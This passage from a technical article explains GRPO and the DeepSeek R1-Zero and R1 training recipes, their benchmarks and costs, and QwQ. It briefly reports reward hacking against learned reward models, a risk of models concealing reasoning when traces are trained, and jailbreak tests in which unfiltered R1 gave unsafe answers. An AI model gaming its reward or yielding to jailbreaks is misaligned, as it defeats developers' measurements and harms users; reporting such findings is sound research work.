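3. Subtract the group's mean reward from $r_i$, so that outputs better than the group's average come out positive and the others negative.
4. Divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they spread.

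The result is the advantage of output $i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight outputs and two have the right answer. If all eight use the tags properly, they get the same format reward, which cancels out when the mean is subtracted. That leaves a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, with a mean of 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right answer therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58.

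*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that when rewards are 0 or 1, the advantage of a right answer is the square root of the ratio of wrong to right answers, here $\sqrt{6/2}$. In a group of 16, a lone right answer has an advantage of 3.87, while each of 15 right answers has an advantage of 0.26, so a rare success counts about fifteen times as much as a routine one. This is useful if the model has found a new way to solve a hard problem, but a lucky guess gets the same weight.

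If all eight answers are right, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The advantages are also zero when all eight answers are wrong. In both cases, the model has used computation to generate eight traces, but the rewards don't change its parameters. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University found that groups with only right answers became more common as training went on. They discarded groups that were all right or all wrong and sampled new questions until each batch was full, which raised their model's AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%.

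As in STaR, the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Even if it solves a problem 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts will contain no right answer.

### The update

GRPO then adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, to increase this quantity:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big)\right]$$

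$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_i \mid q)}, \qquad D_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - 1$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and sampled groups, and $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability the model being trained assigns to output $o_i$ given question $q$. The model that generated the outputs is $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model. The setting $\varepsilon$ controls how far one batch can move the model, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from the reference.

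The ratio $\rho_i$ is an output's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The two probabilities differ because DeepSeek generated 8,192 outputs at a time and used them for 16 successive updates, 512 outputs each, and the model changes with every update. The clip function keeps $\rho_i$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ by replacing any value outside that range with the nearer limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common default, there is no further gain from raising the probability of a good output, or lowering that of a bad one, by more than 20%. This stops a single batch from changing the model too far. Guo and colleagues found that a low $\varepsilon$ cut off learning for many tokens and a high one risked instability. In the first reinforcement learning stage of the finished R1, they set it to 10, so an output could become 11 times as likely before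 the limit applied.

The last term, $\beta D_i$, is the penalty for drifting from the reference model. $D_i$ is zero when both models give the output the same probability. If the trained model gives it half the reference's probability, $D_i$ is 2 − log 2 − 1, or about 0.31. DeepSeek used a $\beta$ of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift but did not keep R1-Zero close to its starting point. Some later work drops the penalty altogether. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a learned reward model is accurate only for text like its training text, so the model being trained must stay close to that text, but a rule that compares answers works just as well on unfamiliar text.

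*DeepSeekMath* gives a more detailed version of the formula, which computes the ratio for each token, gives every token in an output the same advantage and averages over the output's length. Liu and colleagues showed that this averaging penalises each token less in longer wrong answers, so the model drifts towards writing them. An advantage of −0.58 spread over 1,000 tokens penalises each token ten times as much as the same advantage spread over 10,000. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions in a variant called Dr. GRPO, which would give advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 in the worked example. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends the variant when answers keep growing but accuracy does not.

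R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 outputs per question, for a total of about 5.3 million outputs. The run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours and, at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, cost $202,000. That figure excludes the far larger job of training the base model. Guo and colleagues say the run passed through its data 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 questions and doesn't match the total of 80,000 across the four subjects in the supplement's table.

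### GRPO and PPO

GRPO is a simpler version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which developers had widely used to train language models on human preferences. PPO uses the same clipped update but gets its advantages from a value model, a second network that predicts at each token what reward the output will finally earn. Write $V(s_t)$ for its prediction after $t$ tokens, $r_t$ for the reward at token $t$ (zero until the end) and $T$ for the length of the output. With the discount factor set to 1, as is usual for language models, PPO computes

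$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Each $\delta_t$ measures how much one more token raised or lowered the expected reward, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later changes get. At the usual value of 0.95, a change 100 tokens later gets 0.6% of its full weight, and one 1,000 tokens later gets practically none. In a long trace with a single reward at the end, the reward therefore affects early tokens almost entirely through the value model's predictions, which are hard to learn for the same reason.

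If $\lambda$ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out, and the advantage is the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. GRPO computes almost the same thing before it divides by the standard deviation, except that it subtracts the average reward of the answers sampled for the question instead of PPO's learned prediction, which changes from token to token.

DeepSeek's own comparison, reported in the supplement, fits this account. On the MATH problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO with $\lambda$ at 0.95 did considerably worse than GRPO, but with $\lambda$ at 1 it came close. The experiment covered only one small model and one dataset. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* They trained the value model in advance, used a $\lambda$ of 1 for it while keeping 0.95 for the main model, and raised PPO's AIME score from 5.6% to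 49.0%.

GRPO's advantage is therefore mostly that it needs fewer computing resources. A value model is usually about as large as the model it helps to train, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO keeps two sets of weights in memory instead of three. That is a large saving for a model with 671 billion parameters, though sampling many outputs per question offsets some of it. DeepSeek also argued that long traces are harder for a value model to assess, because the early steps of a model that often reverses itself give little indication of whether it will succeed. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to an ideal algorithm with access to the true value function, so at least in the limit it loses nothing by using a measured average instead of a value model.

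PPO usually subtracts the drift penalty from the reward at every token, so the penalty accumulates over the output and may discourage long traces. GRPO puts the penalty in the training objective instead.

### Why DeepSeek did without a reward model

In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek had used GRPO with a learned reward model. This modestly improved a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on worked solutions, raising its MATH score from 46.8% to 51.7% with outputs of at most 1,024 tokens. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek kept the algorithm but used a much larger base model, allowed outputs of up to 32,768 tokens and replaced the learned reward model with rule-based rewards.

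Guo and colleagues said they avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks mainly because of reward hacking. Developers can retrain the reward model when the model they are training starts to exploit it, but this takes more computing power and complicates training. The supplement gives an example in which DeepSeek trained a model using a reward model for helpfulness, and the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell.

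DeepSeek had also tried process reward models. It agreed with Lightman and colleagues that these models were good for ranking finished solutions, but it had three problems when using them in training: general reasoning has no clear unit that counts as a step, neither people nor models could label steps well at scale, and the model being trained learned to exploit the reward model.

Rule-based rewards avoid this kind of exploitation only where a clear right answer exists. Guo and colleagues say a reliable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing, and they leave open how to scale pure reinforcement learning to such tasks.

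### What R1-Zero scored

R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9%, and majority voting raised accuracy to 86.7%. The preprint had reported a pass@1 of 71.0%.

| Test | R1-Zero in *DeepSeek-R1* | R1-Zero in Guo and colleagues | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 71.0% | 77.9% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote | 86.7% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
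| MATH-500, one attempt | 95.9% | 95.9% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 73.3% | 75.8% | 77.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, one attempt | 50.0% | 50.0% | 63.4% |

The o1 figures are for the version in OpenAI's September 2024 launch post. MATH-500 is a 500-problem sample of MATH, and LiveCodeBench collects recent programming contest problems. On AIME, R1-Zero finishes slightly behind o1 by the January figure and slightly ahead by the September one. The programming gap is wide by either account. The climb from 15.6% is the more important result, and it changes little whichever figure is used.

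Most of the improvement came on hard problems. On MATH, which sorts problems into five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the three easiest levels reached 90% to 95% early in training and stayed there. Accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5.

DeepSeek took its maths training questions only from competitions held before 2023, and removed any training text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution. This filter does not catch paraphrases, and the base model's data runs to July 2024, months after AIME 2024, so it could include that exam's problems. R1-Zero's 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad is less likely to be inflated in this way, because that contest took place after the cutoff.

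The method did not work on every base model. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried it on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. These models began to repeat themselves as their outputs grew longer. DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a large enough base model, but its success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that heavy training on maths text can partly make up for size.

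### Longer traces, "wait" and the "aha moment"

R1-Zero's traces grew throughout training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. Longer traces evidently gave the model more chances to check a result or try another method, and training reinforced the traces that ended in right answers.

Guo and colleagues go too far in attributing the growth in output length entirely to the model's own adaptation. At step 8,200 DeepSeek raised the limit on output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The length bias that Liu and colleagues found in GRPO may also have contributed, by penalizing long wrong answers too lightly.

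DeepSeek also counted ten words that it took as signs of reflection, among them "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". Uses of these words rose five- to sevenfold over the run. But the list includes common words such as "but" and "however", and longer traces contain more of every word. The pattern for "wait" is more distinctive. It was hardly used early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

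The best-known passage comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero, working on a problem that asks for the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}} = x$ for $a > 1$. The model squares both sides twice and gets $x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$. Some lines later it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and reworks the problem step by step from the original equation. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" for both the model and its researchers. It believed the right incentives had led the model to develop problem-solving strategies that nobody had taught it.

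The printed excerpt shows the model going back over its work but doesn't show it finding a mistake, so it is a less striking case of self-correction than its fame suggests. The equation with $x^4$ is correct and factors into $(x^2 - x - a)(x^2 + x + 1 - a) = 0$, which leads to the solution. The new attempt starts with the same squaring, and DeepSeek omitted the lines just before the outburst and everything after the restart. Liu and colleagues also found similar phrases in the output of V3-Base before any reinforcement learning.

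According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the *Nature* reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to describe the model in less human terms and to add details about its training data. The paper kept the "aha moment", which it now defines by the sudden rise in the model's use of the word "wait".

### Mixed languages and weak writing

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read. They sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the main languages of the base model's training text. The accuracy reward checked only the final answer, so training did not penalize switching languages.

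R1-Zero also made a poor general assistant compared with DeepSeek-V3, the conventional assistant that DeepSeek had built from the same base model. On Arena-Hard, where a GPT-4 model compares answers to demanding user requests, R1-Zero scored 53.6 and V3 85.5. On a test of following formatting instructions, they scored 46.6% and 86.1%. R1-Zero still matched V3 on general knowledge, scoring 88.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against V3's 88.5%. But it had no training in writing for a reader. After thousands of tokens of reasoning, it typically gave the user only the final answer, with no explanation.

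## DeepSeek-R1: making the trace readable and passing it to smaller models

DeepSeek built R1 to keep R1-Zero's ability without its mixed languages and bare answers. It started again from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it in four stages, alternating between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues tested the model after every stage, calling the unfinished versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, and published the gains and losses from each stage.

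### Cold start and the language reward

The first stage was a cold start, a small round of supervised fine-tuning to teach the model a way of writing before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek collected thousands of questions, had R1-Zero write several traces for each, and kept the readable ones that ended in the right answer. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more traces in that style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek's assistant, DeepSeek-V3, translated mixed-language traces into the language of the question. DeepSeek also replaced the bare answers with worked solutions written from the traces, under instructions to add no new steps.

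According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek had already improved V3's reasoning by distilling an earlier model in the R1 series into it.

In the second stage, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Dev1 with GRPO, the algorithm it had used for R1-Zero, and added a reward for keeping to one language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the trace in the target language}}{\text{all words of the trace}}$$

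If a trace for an English question has 950 English words and 50 Chinese ones, its language-consistency reward is 0.95. DeepSeek added this reward to the ones for accuracy and format.

The language reward can have more influence than its size suggests, because GRPO takes each answer's difference from the mean reward of its group of 16 and divides it by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 answers are right and properly formatted, 15 are entirely in English, and one includes a few Chinese words. That answer gets an advantage of −3.87, whether it is 90% or 99% English. R1-Zero had no language reward, so all 16 answers would have scored the same and it would have learned nothing from them.

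DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward by training a model with 7 billion parameters both with and without it. Without the reward, the traces mixed languages more and more as training went on, but the reward kept them consistent. Maths scores were about the same, but the model trained with the reward did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench's programming problems, perhaps because switching languages sometimes helped or because the extra reward diluted the one for accuracy. DeepSeek accepted this loss for the sake of readability. It ran the experiment only on this small model, so the loss at R1's full size is unknown. R1 is still tuned to Chinese and English, and may reason and even answer in English when a user writes in a third language.

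### 800,000 samples and a second round of reinforcement learning

For the third stage, DeepSeek returned to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 samples, about 600,000 of them for reasoning. Dev2 generated several traces for each question, and DeepSeek kept only those with correct answers, much as STaR had done in 2022. DeepSeek also dropped traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. For some answers that rules could not check, V3 compared the answer with a reference answer.

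The other 200,000 samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and software work such as program repair. V3 generated a trace for some of these, but not for simple messages such as "hello". Maths and code made up three-quarters of the whole set. The average maths sample was about 6,100 tokens long, and the average general one about 1,400.

The fourth stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks and the language reward, and in the last 400 steps added two learned reward models for general requests:

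- The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner and similar lengths. This model scored only the final answer, to avoid interfering with the reasoning.
- The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It scored the trace as well as the answer.

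OpenAI had said in September 2024 that it could not train user preferences or policy compliance onto o1's trace. DeepSeek did both with R1, using the language reward to train a user preference and the safety reward to train policy compliance. Such training risks the concealment that Baker and colleagues later found at OpenAI, although DeepSeek used the safety reward only briefly.

DeepSeek kept this phase short because it had seen reward hacking in a trial run of only about 700 steps with a helpfulness model.

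### What each stage gained and cost

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (maths) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
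| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The cold start doubled the model's score on AlpacaEval, which tests general assistant ability, but made it much worse at mathematics. Its score fell by 18.9 points on AIME and by 30.1 on CNMO, the Chinese national olympiad. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small size of the cold-start set. The second stage recovered 15 of the lost AIME points but added little on AlpacaEval. The third stage, which included software samples, raised the Aider-Polyglot score from 25.6 to 44.8. The last stage added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval but only 1.7 on AIME.

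R1 finished 1.9 points ahead of R1-Zero on AIME but never regained R1-Zero's level on GPQA Diamond or CNMO, a Chinese maths contest that is less likely than AIME to have leaked into the training data. Making the trace readable may account for only part of these lower scores, because R1-Zero's training took about two and a half times as many chip-hours as R1's, and DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero longer outputs towards the end.

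The final jump on Arena-Hard, where a GPT-4 model judges the answers, also needs some caution. V3 had picked the preferred answers for the helpfulness model using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so DeepSeek was rewarding R1 for something close to what the test measures. Human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers, are better evidence. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

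R1 roughly matched the December version of o1 on AIME 2024 (79.8% to 79.2%) and scored slightly higher on LiveCodeBench (65.9% to 63.4%). It trailed on GPQA Diamond (71.5% to 75.7%) and by a wide margin on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions (30.1% to 47.0%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. On AIME 2025, which came out after R1 was trained, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%.

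### A trace designed to be read

DeepSeek designed the voice of R1's traces. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 usually writes "I". For traces in the general samples, DeepSeek asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting. It also asked the model to begin by working out who the user is and what they need, including unstated needs. In one training sample, a user asks for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". The trace opens with "Okay, I need to help the user", followed by a "Hmm" and the choice of an underwater setting and a rhyme scheme.

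Guo and colleagues say they made the trace read like a person's own thoughts for "primarily product-driven" reasons, since users find such a trace more engaging. They concede that the style may elicit "unwarranted trust". They also say the vivid reasoning patterns mainly reflect heuristics that DeepSeek engineered, and do not show that the model has humanlike intelligence.

A "hmm" or "wait" from R1 is weak evidence of careful thought because R1 was trained partly to imitate traces that people and V3 had edited to sound natural. R1-Zero, by contrast, came to use "wait" more often under a reward that ignored wording.

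In one of the maths samples, the model checks its work twice, but only the second check involves a new calculation. The problem asks for the only positive integer $n$ that makes a certain minimum a whole number. The model works out that the minimum is $\sqrt{n^4 + 289}$, then writes "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps". It lists the steps it has just taken and approves them without redoing any of the algebra. Later it tests its answer, $n = 12$, by calculating $\sqrt{20{,}736 + 289} = 145$, a whole number.

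Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports a more basic objection from Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the *Nature* paper. Training rewards every token on the way to a right answer, including dead ends. He thinks it strange to train a model on outcomes alone and conclude that it has learned something about the process.

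His group later tested how raw R1 traces affect readers. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates to each judge R1's answers to eight hard exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. The participants knew the basics of these subjects but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Different groups of 25 saw different explanations. The share of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from the other published figures.

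| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.9% | about 53% | 53.8% |
| The answer and the raw trace | 76.0% | about 55% | 60.4% |
| The answer, with arguments for and against it | 67.7% | about 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them. Their figures are slightly more favorable, since seeing the trace mostly led people to accept more right answers. But it did not help them catch wrong ones, and they still accepted more than half of those. The groups were small enough that differences of a few points could be due to chance. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly reports that people's trust in a model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when the reasoning they saw was flawed.

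A reader of an R1 trace should therefore ignore its tone and look for steps that can be checked independently. This takes some effort because R1's reasoning averaged 8,793 tokens per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems.

### Six smaller models

DeepSeek also trained six smaller models to reason like R1, starting from four models in Alibaba's Qwen family and two in Meta's Llama family. It used distillation, fine-tuning each model on the same 800,000 samples with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Although DeepSeek named them R1-Distill, the reasoning traces they were trained on came from Dev2, before R1 was finished.

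| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
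| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |

The smallest model, which can run on an ordinary laptop, beat GPT-4o on both maths tests. It was far worse at programming, and its GPQA Diamond score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Part of its strength in maths predates DeepSeek's training, because the two smallest Qwen models were already maths specialists.

DeepSeek then tested whether a small model could do as well with reinforcement learning as with distillation. It used the R1-Zero method to train the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps on maths, programming and science questions. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, about level with QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model Alibaba released in November 2024. The distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%, and it also did better on GPQA Diamond (62.1% to 55.0%) and LiveCodeBench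 (57.2% to 40.2%).

Distillation also took much less compute. In the reinforcement learning run, the model generated over 5 million outputs, at 512 per step, whereas the distilled model trained on 800,000 finished samples two or three times. But this comparison leaves out the compute needed to train the large model that produced the traces. Guo and colleagues say that further advances may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. They expected reinforcement learning after distillation to help substantially, but did not try it.

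### What R1 cost to train

DeepSeek first published R1's training cost in *Nature* in September 2025. The total was $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour.

| Item | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Published total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |
| DeepSeek-V3, not included | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

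The published total leaves out the base model, which accounts for nearly all of V3's cost. Adding V3 brings the sum to about $5.9 million, but this covers only the final training runs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes earlier research and experiments from its figure. R1's total includes only H800 time, not the pilot runs that DeepSeek made on older A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model. The sum also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. A Reuters report carried by CTV News gave the training time as 80 hours on 512 chips, but that time accounts for only the $82,000 for R1 itself.

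Outsiders disputed DeepSeek's cost claims long before the $294,000 figure appeared. Sun and Mackenzie (2025) reported in February that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI work, considered DeepSeek's claims exaggerated and Google's Gemini more efficient. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports estimates of V3's real cost ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Some of that range may reflect what each estimate includes, since building a company that can carry out a final training run costs far more than the run itself.

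R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, welcomed the precedent because outsiders can hardly judge a system's risks if its makers don't disclose how they built it. But DeepSeek did not release its full training data, so nobody else can repeat the training exactly. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by the writer of a published critique, raises the question of what standards should apply to large models presented as scientific achievements.

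### Open weights, visible traces and the reaction

DeepSeek (2025) released R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. The release included the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models, and DeepSeek explicitly allowed people to train other models on R1's outputs. R1 was free to use on DeepSeek's website and app through a mode called DeepThink. This mode showed users the full trace, while OpenAI showed only summaries of o1's traces.

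DeepSeek charged developers $2.19 per million output tokens, about one twenty-seventh of o1-preview's price. At that rate, a trace of 8,793 tokens cost about 2 cents.

DeepSeek's own service uses a filter that sends suspicious conversations to V3 for review, but anyone who downloads R1's weights gets the model without it. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the filter using jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. R1 gave unsafe responses 85.9% of the time without the filter and 4.3% with it. V3 without the filter gave them 36.4% of the time, so R1's extra training, including its safety reward, had left it much easier to jailbreak than DeepSeek's ordinary assistant. Guo and colleagues advise developers to add a similar filter.

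After the release, investors sold shares in Nvidia and other technology companies because they feared that cheaper models would threaten the leaders in AI. By September 2025, R1 had 10.9 million downloads on Hugging Face, more than any other open-weight model there. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 might have taken some inspiration from R1. DeepSeek denied training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Tunstall could not entirely rule this out, but said other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that its method worked without those outputs.

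## QwQ, Kimi k1.5 and low-cost replications, November 2024 to mid-2025

DeepSeek and Alibaba both responded to o1 with preview models before R1 was released. On 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview came out, DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview on its chat website. A week later, Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview, which anyone could download. Both models showed users their raw reasoning traces, which OpenAI hid for its own model.

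### Two previews with visible traces

DeepSeek (2024) advertised R1-Lite-Preview as performing at o1-preview's level on AIME and MATH, and reported that its AIME score rose steadily as its traces grew longer. It scored 52.5% on AIME, against 44.6% for o1-preview, and 91.6% on MATH, against 85.5%, according to *Reasoning Revealed*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. It led on only three of the six benchmarks DeepSeek chose. DeepSeek limited users to 50 messages a day and published no model card or training details, according to Maginative's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Challenges OpenAI with New Reasoning Model*. The preview was also smaller than R1 and had a different base model, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, so its scores are weak evidence of how R1 developed.

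Alibaba Cloud said QwQ stands for "Qwen with Questions". The preview model has 32.5 billion parameters, and its licence allows commercial use. Qwen reported scores of 50.0% on AIME, 90.6% on MATH-500, 65.2% on GPQA and 50.0% on LiveCodeBench.

Other laboratories reported the same two maths scores but lower scores on the other two tests. Guo and colleagues list the preview at 54.5% on GPQA Diamond and 41.9% on LiveCodeBench, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, gave 40.6% for LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems, so the testers may have used different ones. Qwen did not specify in its post which part of GPQA it used. The preview was good at competition maths in all these reports, but its science and programming scores are uncertain by about ten points.

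Qwen's model card, *QwQ-32B-Preview*, warns that the model may switch languages unexpectedly and may reason in circles without reaching a conclusion. In *QwQ*, Willison (2024) reports that the model switched languages when he tried it on release day. He asked in English for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, and the model answered in Chinese, writing for 227 seconds before it produced the picture.

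Qwen's own showcase trace illustrates the second fault. The task is to add one pair of parentheses to 1 + 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 9 so that it equals 479. The model tries one grouping after another and calculates each correctly, but it keeps no record of them. It works out 1 + 2 × (3 + 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 9) = 275 three times. Several times it considers creating a subtraction or a division, though the equation contains neither. It finally finds the correct answer, 1 + 2 × (3 + 4 × 5 + 6) × 7 + 8 × 9, and checks the sum again. A pair of parentheses can go in only 36 places here, so a methodical search would have been short.

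Neither company explained how it had trained its preview. Qwen listed several lines of research in its post, including process reward models and reinforcement learning, but did not say which it had used for the model.

### QwQ-32B and what Qwen left out

The finished QwQ-32B came out on 5 March 2025, six weeks after R1. This time Qwen outlined the training:

1. Qwen began from a cold-start checkpoint.
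2. It applied reinforcement learning to maths and programming only. A checker compared each maths answer with the known one, and a server ran each program against test cases. Scores in both subjects kept rising as training went on.
3. It added a short second stage of reinforcement learning for general abilities, with rewards from a general reward model and some rule-based checks. This improved instruction following, agreement with human preferences and the use of tools, with no significant loss in maths or programming.

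The recipe resembles R1's but omits R1's return to the base model halfway through. The results were also close in Qwen's own comparison, where QwQ-32B trailed R1 slightly on two tests and led on the other three.

| Test | QwQ-32B | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| LiveBench (mixed, regularly renewed questions) | 73.1 | 71.6 |
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 83.9 | 83.3 |
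| BFCL (calling software tools) | 66.4 | 62.8 |

Qwen's chart otherwise included only o1-mini and two of the distilled R1 models. TechTalks' *Alibaba’s QwQ-32B reasoning model matches DeepSeek-R1, outperforms OpenAI o1-mini* (2025) pointed out that QwQ-32B was behind o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3, none of which were on the chart.

R1 has 671 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as QwQ-32B's 32.5 billion, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The two models therefore do a similar amount of computation per token, and QwQ-32B's main advantage is that it needs less memory. Willison (2025) reported in *QwQ-32B* that compressed versions took up 17.2 to 34.8 gigabytes, which a well-equipped laptop can hold. R1 needs about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

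Qwen did not publish the training questions, the reinforcement learning algorithm, the number of steps or the computing cost. On NVIDIA's *qwen / qwq-32b* page, every entry about the training data reads "Unknown". The most serious omission is the cold-start data. Qwen presented the model as evidence of what reinforcement learning can do, and Alibaba (2025) called reinforcement learning the core technique behind it. But DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on the same base model, without a cold start, had reached only 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for distillation. If Qwen's cold start used many traces from a stronger model, much of QwQ-32B's ability may have come from those traces, but outsiders can't check this without the data.

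The preview's faults had not entirely disappeared in QwQ-32B. In the model card, Qwen tells developers to pick tokens with some randomness, because always taking the most probable one can lead to endless repetition. Developers can also use a setting that discourages repeats, but high values sometimes make the model mix languages.

### Kimi k1.5: long traces without a value model

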